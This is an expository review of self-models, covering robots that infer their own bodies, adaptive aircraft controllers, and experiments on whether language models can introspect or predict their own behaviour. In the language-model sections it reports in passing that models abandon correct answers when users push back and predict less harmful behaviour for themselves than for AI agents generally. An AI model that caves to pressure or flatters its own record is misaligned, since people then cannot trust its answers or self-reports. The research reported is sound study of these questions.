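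Researchers can look for internal models more directly by training a probe, a small program that estimates the state of the world from a network's internal activity. They then alter that activity and check whether the network acts as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues point out that part of the model may be in the probe rather than the network. They also warn of circular reasoning, because a system that responds sensibly to such changes must already have a causal model. This is much less of a problem if researchers observe the sensible response rather than assume it. The response must be specific to count as evidence, since flipping the thermostat's switch by hand also changes what it does next. In a system that plans with a world model, altering the stored effect of one action should change only the plans that depend on that action.

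## Self-models in robots and simple controllers

A system with an accurate model of its surroundings can still fail if the system itself has changed. A walking robot with a perfect map of a room may still fall over if one of its legs has broken. To predict what its actions will do, the robot also needs an accurate model of its own body.

### Four marks of a self-model

*Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) defines a self-model as a general-purpose representation of a robot's shape and structure that the robot can acquire at any time without human help. Under a broader definition that also covers networks and heating controls, a self-model is about the system itself, guides the system's actions, can be wrong, and is corrected by evidence.

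A sensor reading of a robot's elbow angle is about the robot, guides its movements, and can be wrong if the sensor is faulty. But it gives only the present angle, not where the hand would be if the elbow bent further, and the reading alone provides no way to correct an error. A stored label, such as a serial number, is also about the robot, but nothing corrects it if it is wrong.

A world model that includes the robot's body is hard to tell apart from a self-model. A network that predicts the next frame of a video may predict a robot's arm as accurately as the cups on the table. The network has a self-model only if it distinguishes the arm as the part that the robot's own commands move.

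A thermostat can have a self-model consisting of one number. Suppose it must warm a room from 16 to 19 °C by 7 a.m. It stores the rate at which its heater warms the room, 0.15 °C a minute, and the rate at which the room loses heat, 0.05 °C a minute. The room should warm by 0.1 °C a minute, so the thermostat turns the heater on at 6.30. One morning, the room warms by only 0.025 °C a minute. Either the heater has lost half its power, or someone has left a window open and the loss has risen to 0.125 °C a minute. The thermostat can test which by turning the heater off for a few minutes. If the room cools by 0.05 °C a minute, the heater has lost power, and the thermostat can halve its figure for the heater and start at 5 a.m. the next day.

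The thermostat's figure for the heater has all four marks of a self-model, if the heater counts as part of the system. Its figure for heat loss is a very small world model. The thermostat can correct the right figure only because it can separate its own effect on the temperature from the room's.

### Separating what a system did from what happened to it

The usual explanation of how animals make this separation has three steps. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, which *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) calls an efference copy or corollary discharge. From the copy, the brain predicts what the movement will feel, look or sound like. It then subtracts the prediction from the actual sensation:

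external part ≈ s − ŝ(m),

where s is the sensation, m the command and ŝ(m) the predicted sensation. Garner and Egbert (2022), in *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli*, describe an experiment that supports this account. A device presses on a person's finger, and the person tries to reproduce the force with the other hand. People who press directly on the finger consistently press too hard, as if they felt their own push less. The effect is weaker when they push through a lever to one side.

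Robots can use the same method. *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures* (2019) describes a humanoid that learned how its own movements changed what its camera saw. It could then use its predictions to remove its moving arm from the image while keeping the objects behind it. In another experiment, a robot learned to predict and cancel the noise of its own motors. When it stood still and listened to a simulated robot moving, its joint and motor signals did not match the noise, and it cancelled less of it.

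The comparison can also reveal that the prediction is out of date. Suppose a robot's motor normally adds 6 units of noise and its microphone picks up 9, so 3 units come from elsewhere. If a worn bearing raises the motor's noise to 8, the microphone picks up 11, and subtracting 6 leaves 5 units, although only 3 come from elsewhere. If the extra 2 units appear whenever the motor runs and vanish whenever it stops, that pattern is evidence that the robot itself has changed. A circuit that always subtracts 6 has a command copy but cannot use that evidence, so it lacks the fourth mark.

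### A robot that worked out its own shape

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson reported a four-legged robot that inferred the structure of its own body, and did so again after losing part of a leg. It had eight motorised joints, each with an angle sensor, and two sensors for the tilt of its main body. The program did not contain the layout of these parts, but it searched only flat arrangements of eight limbs.

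The robot began with an arbitrary movement and recorded how its body tilted. The program then built 15 simulated bodies and adjusted them to match the recorded tilt as closely as possible. Because different bodies can tilt the same way during one movement, the program looked for a movement that would make the simulated bodies' predictions differ most. The robot carried out that movement, and the program revised the simulated bodies to fit all the results so far. After 16 rounds, the program used the most accurate simulated body to search for a way to walk forward.

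The researchers compared this method with two others that used random movements. All three used 16 physical movements and roughly the same amount of computing. Each method had 30 runs with the intact robot and 30 after the damage, and the runs after the damage all started from the best model of the intact body. The broken leg part was 9.7 cm long.

| Method | Intact robot: runs that found the right arrangement of parts | Damaged robot: average error in the length of the broken part |
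|---|---|---|
| 16 random movements, then modelling | 7 of 30 | 5.60 cm |
| Random movements alternating with modelling | 8 of 30 | 4.55 cm |
| Movements chosen to separate the candidates | 13 of 30 | 2.17 cm |

The difference between 13 and 8 successes in 30 could easily be due to chance. The result after the damage is much stronger, since the gap between 4.55 and 2.17 cm is about four standard errors.

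The self-model was also good enough for planning movement. The researchers used the best model of the intact body to generate 30 gaits, which generally moved the real robot forward, while random movements did not. The robot did not travel exactly as far as the model predicted, probably in part because friction is hard to simulate. After the lower part of one leg came off, the program found that the leg was shorter and produced a different gait that still moved the robot forward. At this stage, the program could change only the sizes of the limbs in the model, so it could not have discovered that a leg had come loose and reattached somewhere else.

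Ashby's homeostat also recovered from changes to its own structure, but it had to try each new setting on itself. This robot did most of its trial and error in simulation, running nearly 300,000 simulated trials and making only 16 physical movements in each run after the damage. The program could not compare its models directly with the real body, but it could measure how much the candidate models disagreed. In runs with the intact robot, this disagreement correlated moderately with the models' error (0.425).

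### Later self-modelling robots

Later robots learned their shape with neural networks. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021), a network learned to predict which points in space a robot's body would occupy in any posture, with an error of about 1% of the robot's workspace. Such a model can be used for many tasks, because reaching a target and avoiding an obstacle both depend on where the body will be.

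That system needed five depth cameras. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) used one ordinary camera, which took 12,000 small pictures of a four-jointed arm as it moved through its range. They then replaced one link of the arm with a bent one. The network's predictions no longer matched the camera's pictures until they retrained it on pictures of the bent arm. The mismatch is a clear example of evidence that a self-model is wrong.

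A robot's camera may show other bodies as well as its own, so the robot has to work out which one is its own. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a humanoid that has 29 joints. The network received the robot's joint angles and the outlines of the bodies in view, but no label showing which outline was the robot's. It learned from timing, because the joint angles at a given moment should match one outline in a picture taken at that moment but probably none in a picture taken at another. It picked the right body in 99.7% of test pictures that included a human and 99.5% of those that included an identical robot. Two general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 43% and 63% with the same pictures and joint angles, where guessing would give about 50%.

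The researchers then used the outlines that the network had picked to train a three-dimensional model of the robot's body. When they deliberately mislabelled half the outlines, the overlap between the predicted and actual body fell from 0.90 to 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match. With the properly trained model, the robot brought its hand close enough to a small lamp in 44 of 50 attempts and reached the lamp through a hole in a board in 10 of 14 tests. The model covers shape but not weight or balance, so the researchers had to hold the robot up while it copied a person's whole-body movements.

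Exploratory movements can help a damaged robot learn its new shape, but they might damage it further. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) avoids them by inferring the shape from motion sensors while the robot walks with its usual gait. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, found that blurred or noisy images and cluttered backgrounds seriously degraded existing vision-based systems, although cleaning up the images restored most of the performance.

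### Networks that predict themselves

A network can also learn to predict its own internal activity. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify handwritten digits, small photographs and film reviews. They gave some of the networks the extra task of predicting the activity of their own hidden layers, so that training minimised

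w_c · (classification error) + w_s · (self-prediction error),

where the two weights set the importance of each task. On all three tasks, self-prediction made the networks simpler. The weights in their final layers were less spread out, and an estimate of their effective number of parameters was lower. Accuracy usually stayed the same or fell slightly, though it rose a little on the film reviews.

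The change makes sense because training can alter the activity as well as the prediction. Suppose the activity is a and the network predicts c·a. The squared error is (1 − c)²a², which training can reduce by moving c toward 1 or a toward 0. Reducing the activity therefore makes the network easier to predict.

These predictions are not self-models by the four marks, because they did not affect what the networks did. The researchers removed the extra outputs before measuring complexity. In the digit networks, the final layer received the activity it had to predict, so it could have succeeded by copying that activity, which is more like reading a sensor than using a model. The baseline networks had no extra task, so it would also help to test networks that predict something other than themselves.

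The system in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) came closer to having a self-model. It disabled parts of its own network, alone and in pairs, and recorded the effect on its performance. It then learned from these records to predict the effect of disabling pairs it had not yet tried. Across 30 runs, raising the number of pairs it tried from 4 to 56 cut the average prediction error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. In a control experiment, shuffling which effect belonged to which pair raised the error from 0.0138 to 0.0740, so the predictor had learned something specific about the network.

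The system then used the predictor to choose changes to its own structure. Its regret, which measures how far its choices fell short of the best available, was 0.26, compared with 0.38 for random choices. All four marks are present. But a policy that used the recorded results directly, without a learned model, did about as well. The predictor was also unreliable for pairs of parts that mattered mainly in combination, where adding up their separate effects would be most misleading.

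### An aircraft that estimates its own controls

Adaptive flight control is a hard case for the four marks, because it seems to satisfy all of them without any obvious step toward agency. Ward, Monaco and Bodson, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Parameter Identification Algorithm for Reconfigurable Control*, tested a controller on an F-16 that kept estimating how the aircraft responded to its own control surfaces. Apart from some terms that the program calculated separately, it described the aircraft's pitching motion as

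pitch acceleration = θ₁q + θ₂α + θ₃δₛ + θ₄δₐ + θ₅,

where q is the pitch rate and α the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The elevons are the left and right tail surfaces; δₛ measures how far they move together and δₐ how far they move in opposite directions. The program chose the θ values that best fitted recent measurements, with penalties for sudden changes and for implausible values. Another program used them to decide how to move the control surfaces.

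Errors in the estimates could have serious effects. During one flight, the estimate of θ₃ went to zero, as if moving the elevons together no longer affected pitch, and the nose dropped. The engineers traced the fault to small errors in calculating how rolling and turning affect pitch. They changed the weighting of past data and set a limit that kept the estimate away from zero.

In a later test, the software simulated the loss of the left elevon by letting it float with the airflow. The estimate of θ₃ halved, and θ₄ went from zero to the same size as θ₃. This is expected with only one working elevon, because commanding both together has half the effect, and commanding them in opposite directions changes the pitch now that the two effects no longer cancel. The aircraft landed safely with the simulated damage, in a crosswind and gusts.

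The θ values are about the aircraft, guide its actions, can be wrong and change in response to evidence. If the four-legged robot's body counts as part of the system, so does the aircraft's, and the controller has a self-model. Excluding the body would make the θ values a world model, but the same would then be true of the robot's models, which described its legs and not its program.

Two tests on a NASA F-15 show what happens when one of the marks, guiding action, is missing. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) reports that the controller's stored data described the aircraft with square engine nozzles, although it now had round ones. An estimator found the resulting error in flight, including a change of more than 50% in how the angle of attack affected pitch. But the program recorded these corrections without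 passing them to the controller.

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes a later phase that tested a controller that responded to damage without identifying what had changed. The controller contained a fixed, simplified model of the aircraft and adjusted a separate set of weights whenever the aircraft did not respond as intended. When one tail surface was stuck, these adjustments generally improved the pitch response but made the aircraft prone to oscillate in roll. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) calls such methods control adaptation and argues that self-modelling works better for very large changes.

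### Evidence of agency or of good control

A self-model is useful to any controller whose body may change, so having one is weak evidence that a controller is an agent. The F-16's controller, for example, followed the pilot's commands and was designed to match a response that engineers had specified. Even very cheap machines can have self-models. In *Control of Unknown Quadrotors from a Single Throw* (Blaha, Smeur and Remes, 2024), someone throws a small four-rotor drone into the air without any of its control settings. The drone moves its rotors for 450 milliseconds, fits 52 numbers describing its own response, and uses them to level itself. It recovered in every live test, from throws as low as 3.5 metres, with software that runs on the microcontrollers in ordinary drones.

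It might be more telling if a system decided when to investigate itself. *Online Control Design for Learn-to-Fly*, by Snyder, Bacon and colleagues, describes an aircraft that added small test movements to its controls to learn its own aerodynamics. This was difficult because a good controller suppresses disturbances, including the ones it needs to learn from. In one flight, the program began with a model of a stable aircraft, although the real one was so unstable that a human pilot could barely control it. The aircraft pitched sharply for a few seconds until the program corrected its estimates, and then flew level.

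Engineers had programmed these test movements in advance. A system that weighed what it might learn about itself against the risk of disturbing the flight would do more than carry out programmed movements. Even so, a simple rule could cover many such cases, such as one that turns off the thermostat's heater to diagnose why the room is cold. The four-legged robot did choose its own experiments, but only to find the best-fitting model, and its designers set its goal of walking forward.

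### Agency without a self-model

Agency may not require a self-model. A bacterium meets Barandiaran and colleagues' strict definition of agency without a model of its own body. It maintains its boundary membrane but does not have to represent it, and it can swim toward food by responding to whether conditions are improving.

Even separating self-caused sensations from external ones may be unnecessary. Garner and Egbert simulated a two-wheeled robot that had to approach a light, with a network of ten artificial neurons as its controller. They mixed a signal from each motor into the light sensor on the same side:

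sensor input = 0.5 · ψ(m) + 0.5 · s,

where s is the light, m the motor's output and ψ the interference it causes. The network had the information it needed to predict the interference and subtract it. But when the researchers used simulated evolution to find good controllers, the successful ones tended to regulate their movements so as to control the interference, and some even depended on it. All of them descended from controllers that could already find the light without interference, which may have favoured small adjustments over a new prediction mechanism. The experiment still shows that prediction is not the only solution.

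*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* notes that many organisms, including relatively simple ones, have circuits that use copies of motor commands. Such a circuit amounts to a self-model if it adjusts when the body changes, for example when an animal grows or loses a limb.

The best argument for requiring a self-model applies to agents that must adapt to many kinds of change. If the changes in Richens and Everitt's theorem include damage to the system's own body, the causal model it requires must cover how the body affects the outcome. A broadly adaptable agent therefore needs some knowledge of its body, but that knowledge can be part of its general world model. The argument does not apply to a bacterium, which can pursue food successfully without being able to cope with every change to its body.

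## Self-models in language models

A robot can demonstrate that it has a self-model by walking again after being damaged. A language model has no body to test this way, but it can fluently answer questions about how it reached an answer or what it would do in some situation. These replies are evidence about a self-model only if the model uses one to produce them.

### Why self-descriptions are weak evidence

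Language models learn from human writing, including people's accounts of their own thoughts and much text about AI. A model can therefore describe hesitation or surprise convincingly by imitating this writing. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, calls language models "almost preternaturally ill-suited to trustworthy self reports", because they have vast memories and training rewards them for plausible and pleasing answers.

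Even a true statement that a language model makes about itself can come from training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer, the usual type of network for language models. The model may have learned to say this without examining its own structure.

A dispute over sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses words, shows how such a report can mislead. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts that Comsa and Shanahan (*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, 2025) found that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues replied that a model generally reports a low temperature when the prompt asks for a "factual" sentence. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection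 in AI* (2025), they propose comparing the model's report with the guess of a different model that reads the same prompt and sentence. If the second model guesses as accurately, the report is no evidence that the first model has access to the setting.

### A thermostat that displays its own temperature

Suppose a thermostat has a second sensor on its circuit board and displays the board's temperature. The table applies Lindsey's four criteria for introspective awareness to this display, followed by a fifth standard, the comparison with another system.

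| Standard | What it requires | The display |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report is true | Meets it if the sensor works |
| Grounding | A different internal state would have produced a different report | Meets it |
| Internality | The system does not infer its state from its own earlier outputs | Meets it |
| Metacognitive representation | The system registers a fact about its state before reporting it, and does not just translate the state into words | Does not meet it, because the display only translates the reading |
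| Privileged access | The report is better than another system could give from the same outside information | Meets it against an observer without a thermometer |

Accuracy, grounding and privileged access therefore cannot distinguish a self-model from an instrument, although privileged access excludes reports that anyone could have worked out from outside. The thermostat's display also lacks two of the four marks of a self-model, because it does not guide what the thermostat does and nothing corrects it if the sensor drifts.

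In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that introspection in the strong sense requires both privileged access and something like metacognitive representation. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of a network's activity passes a threshold. The rule could detect tampering reliably without representing the network's state as a state of its own. An overheating light on a thermostat would work the same way. Singh and colleagues conclude that accurate reports can't establish whether a model introspects in this sense without experiments in which introspection and simple detection predict different results and, ultimately, evidence about how the network is organised inside.

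Testing for privileged access is still a useful first check. In an earlier experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, models learned from examples to predict labels computed from their own internal activity. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input words alone, and these matched or outperformed the models. When the labels were unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

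### Predicting its own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (2024), by Binder and colleagues, tested whether a language model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. It defines introspection as a model's access to facts about itself that cannot be derived from its training data alone. The researchers trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second to predict the first model's behaviour from records of it. The first model's predictions were more accurate than the second's. However, the first model did poorly when the behaviour involved long outputs, such as writing a story, and the training did not help with related tasks such as coordinating with copies of itself.

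A model could predict its own behaviour better than an observer can by working through the hypothetical question as if someone had really asked it, then reporting on its answer. A thermostat could do the same if it had a test mode in which someone types in 18 °C and the display shows whether the heater would come on. The display would be more accurate than any observer who had not worked out the thermostat's thresholds, although the thermostat only runs its ordinary rule. A second thermostat with the same settings would predict the first one equally well. This resembles another objection by Song and colleagues, summarised by Lindsey, that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself.

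Later results conflict. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested 21 open models, partly on grammar. A model's judgements about sentences matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than other models' probabilities, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which calls the overall evidence mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

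On the other side, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped to predict their behaviour more than explanations from models in other families, even when those models were stronger. Explanations from a closely related model might have helped as much, so similarity could account for the advantage. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) used a benchmark designed to separate self-modelling from outside inference, and also concluded that leading models have privileged access to their own policies.

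*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is the broadest test. It tested whether 12 models could predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back, separately for each school or university subject. Blandfort and Pawar then correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behaviour.

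| What the model received | Prediction about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 when asked about capable AI agents in general |
| Its own record in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28 for a different model reading the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 when asked about AI agents in general; 0.35 for the average of other models' predictions about themselves |

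The last figure puts the model at a slight disadvantage, because averaging several predictions removes noise. But each model's predictions also fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted the other models' behaviour. Models differed widely on some of the evaluations, so there were differences for self-predictions to capture. Asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general did consistently lower predicted rates of harmful behaviour, by about 15 percentage points.

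These results are strong evidence against treating a model's forecasts of its own behaviour as self-knowledge. They are weaker evidence on whether it can report a present state, since a person can know what they are thinking now and still misjudge how they would behave in an emergency.

### Describing preferences learned in training

Lindsey summarises an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky decisions and then asked them about their tendencies. The models could describe themselves as risk-seeking.

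Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used preferences that no model could guess. They trained models from the Qwen3 family to make choices for 100 fictional characters. One character might be Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine, with a random weight for each of five attributes such as noise and price. The correct choice was the machine with the higher value of

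U(x) = Σ pᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where pᵢ is the character's weight for attribute i, xᵢ is the machine's value on it, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of its range. Training included the choices but never the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to state the weights, and compared its answer with the weights that best explained its choices.

Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices already followed the intended weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its stated weights matched its choices poorly (0.25). Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although no one had trained the model to report anything. Some smaller models learned to choose well, but their reports were worse than chance.

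Atkinson and colleagues suspected that a model can report a preference only if training stores it early enough in the network for later layers to put it into words. A 14-billion-parameter model that could not report accurately became much better at it when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. They also estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. Across 32 pairs of models, the two patterns of contribution were more similar in accurate reporters (0.34) than in inaccurate ones (0.08). This is evidence of grounding because it suggests that the choice and the report partly share a cause.

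It is less clear that the report is about the model. The weights describe Gregor Samsa's preferences in washing machines, and a model could recall them the way it recalls facts about anyone else. Singh and colleagues note a similar limit in earlier work by Plunkett and colleagues, where a model might report accurately from stored knowledge instead of monitoring its decision as it happens.

### Noticing an inserted concept

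Lindsey's main experiment, first released in 2025, tests reports about a present state. To find a pattern that represents bread, for example, the experimenter records a network's activity when someone asks it about bread and subtracts its average activity when the same question is about other words. The result is a list of numbers, v. While the model processes a new prompt, the experimenter adds a multiple of v to the activity h in one layer:

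h ← h + α · v,

where α sets the strength. The text stays the same, so the model cannot learn about the injection by reading it. The prompt explains that researchers can inject "thoughts" and asks whether the model detects one and what it is about.

An answer counted as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. This order excludes answers in which the model could have inferred the injection from its own earlier words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injections also did not make it answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

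In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of usable responses and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%, again with no false alarms. The models named the right concept much less often, at most about 14% and 13% of the time, respectively. In 75% of the 4,733 cases where Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

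Stopping the injection before the model began its answer hardly changed how often the model reported an injection, but at later layers it greatly reduced mentions of the right concept. The model may therefore name the concept correctly mostly because the injection keeps pushing it toward the word. Under a strong injection, Qwen said in 29% of usable responses that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Its detection rate at that layer was higher than either figure. At many other layers, however, it was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

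Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found more evidence that a model can report the content of an injection. Their Qwen model usually denied that a concept had been injected earlier, although its middle layers carried a clear signal of the injection. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the share of injections the model reported rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The information its answers gave about which of nine concepts had been injected rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, out of a possible log₂ 9, or about 3.17. Lederman and Mahowald object that an injection could make a concept more likely to appear in the answer without the model recognising it.

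A language model's denials are also weak evidence about its internal states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied whether models can detect changes injected into their internal activity, and traced this ability in Gemma 3 27B to two groups of internal features. One group produces a default answer of "no", and the other suppresses that answer when the activity has been disturbed. Before assistant training, Gemma reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. In a second model, OLMo, the ability to distinguish these trials appeared after training that compared better and worse answers. Disabling the part of Gemma's activity associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%.

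### Anomaly detection or introspection

By late 2026, several groups had found that models can detect injections, and the main dispute was over what this detection involves. In Lindsey's design, only trials with an injection have an unusual internal state. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept, without any tampering inside the network. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these trials as injections. When the researchers also offered "the text was manipulated" as an answer, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly said nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect irregularity in general.

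Models can also make the opposite mistake and report an injected concept as something they saw. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) injected concepts into models that process images. With one version of the prompt, the injected concept appeared in 49% of the models' reports of what they had seen, and only 2.7% of trials had a clean, correct report of an injected thought.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection, if the report depends on the internal change and does not simply translate it into an answer. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text and asked the model which one, with "none" as another option. Three models named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. They chose concepts that were easy to locate, so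 accuracy would probably be lower for concepts in general. They found that one group of attention heads affects whether a model reports a change, while one or two heads in a later layer help to select the position. When they combined the first group's outputs from a trial with an injection at one position and the later heads' outputs from a trial with an injection at another, the model usually named the position from the later heads' trial.

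Locating a disturbance takes more internal structure than merely detecting one, but a simple mechanism could still do it. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested how difficult the task is. They injected a disturbance into one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to find it from the network's activity. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance. By the end of its basic training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. Even in a network with random weights, the classifier scored 37.2%, against about 11% for guessing. The disturbance thus leaves a trace that a simple classifier can detect before the network has learned anything, and a model could report its position without any general ability to examine itself.

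Zou and colleagues and Singh and colleagues disagree partly about how to define introspection. If it is a report that depends on an internal change and involves some processing beyond translation, the best injection results qualify, but an overheating warning light might qualify too. If introspection requires the system to represent its own states as its own, the experiments have not established that it occurs.

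### Using the information to choose

A self-model must also guide the system's behavior. Lindsey tested one possible use of a self-model, distinguishing the model's own words from words someone else had inserted. The experimenter inserted an irrelevant word such as "bread" as Claude Opus 4.1's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. It did so less often if the experimenter had injected the concept of bread into its activity before the word appeared, and it sometimes invented a reason for having said it. Injecting the concept after the word had no similar effect, and injecting an unrelated concept before the word had less effect. The content of the earlier state therefore mattered, although the injection may just have made "bread" seem a more likely reply when the model looked back at the conversation.

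Ackerman studied models' choices rather than their self-reports, as researchers do with animals. In the Delegate Game, a model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate whose record it had seen, with the aim of maximising the team's score. A model that can use its own confidence should delegate the questions it would get wrong. Many models did so to some extent, even after Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. The effect was weak and varied between sets of questions. Across 17 model versions and four question sets, the highest correlation between answering a question correctly before the game and choosing to answer it during the game was 0.3.

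In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and asked it to choose a different one. To succeed, the model had to work out what it would have said and avoid it. As a control, Ackerman told the model only that its response had been lost in transmission. Some recent models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong than in the control, and none of the simpler explanations Ackerman tested accounted for the GPT models' success.

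*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports larger effects. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 questions with four options each. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen answer, adjusted to match its accuracy. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, declining to answer, which it chose 56.6% of the time. Its earlier confidence predicted these choices far better than the difficulty or wording of the questions did. It was equally likely to answer or decline when that confidence was about 77%. Because the researchers measured confidence before declining was possible, these results are good evidence that the model's choices depended on something related to its own chance of being right.

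The researchers also changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B along a direction meant to represent confidence. The model declined 66.5% of the time with the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push toward high confidence. This is weaker evidence for the role of confidence than it looks, because a direction that represented only reluctance to decline could have had the same effect. The researchers found the direction by comparing questions where the best answer was much more probable than declining with questions where the two were closer. The model always picks the most probable option, so this gap determines whether it declines. A direction taken from the first round, when the model could not decline, would provide a cleaner test.

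Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, propose combining use and report. Researchers would find an internal variable that seems to model the system's own attention, change it, and check whether the system's priorities and its description of itself both shift as predicted. They offer this as a step toward a test for consciousness in AI. It would test a self-report better than conversation does, but a simple device could pass a version of it. If the thermostat's board sensor also switched the device off above 60 °C, warming the sensor would raise the displayed temperature and, with enough heat, shut the device down. One internal variable would then control both the report and the action, much as confidence might control both a model's stated certainty and its decision to decline.

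A thermostat cannot find out that its sensor is wrong. To test whether a language model can detect a fault in itself, an experimenter could disable part of the network that it needs for geography questions and then show it which of its answers were wrong. A model with a correctable self-model should start to delegate geography questions and continue to answer the others. The experimenter would compare the model with a program that tallies right and wrong answers for each subject and delegates any subject in which it has been doing badly.

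## Goals of the system's own

A system that could detect its own faults might still have nothing to gain by correcting them. On one influential view, a thermostat is not an agent for this reason, because its target temperature matters to its owner but not to the thermostat. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) explains the difference in terms of function. A user or designer gives a thermostat its function, whereas the parts of an organism have functions because they help maintain the organism.

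### Self-production and fragility

Barandiaran and colleagues trace their three strict conditions for agency, which the thermostat failed earlier, to one kind of organisation. The first condition is individuality. A table, a lamp and a pen form a unit only because an observer is interested in grouping them as a workplace. A living cell, by contrast, makes the molecules that carry out its reactions and the membrane that holds them together, and these make further production possible. This self-production distinguishes the cell from its surroundings without an observer's help. A process belongs to the system if it depends on other processes in the network, helps to sustain others, and would run down in isolation. Sugar in the surrounding water affects the cell but does not depend on it, so it belongs to the environment.

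The second condition, asymmetry of interaction, requires the system to be the source of what it does. Energy is an unreliable guide to this, because a gliding bird uses the wind's energy and still steers. Statistical influence is unreliable too, since a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move almost identically on the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for changes that the system makes to the terms of the interaction:

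dS/dt = F_Q(S, E), dE/dt = G_Q(S, E), Δp = H_T(S),

where S is the state of the system, E the state of the environment, and Q the conditions that govern how they affect each other. The system can change some of these conditions, p, during an interval T. The diver's muscles replace solid ground with free fall, and gravity does the rest. A thermostat arguably does something similar when it turns on a heater. The paper concedes that whether something counts as a condition or as an ordinary variable is often the modeller's choice.

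Barandiaran and colleagues use fragility to explain the third condition, norms. Unlike a stone, which lasts until something destroys it, a cell lasts only while its reactions replace what decays. Some of the things it could do therefore keep it alive, and others kill it. The researchers argue that this gives the cell a standard of success that no observer imposed, and they quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal".

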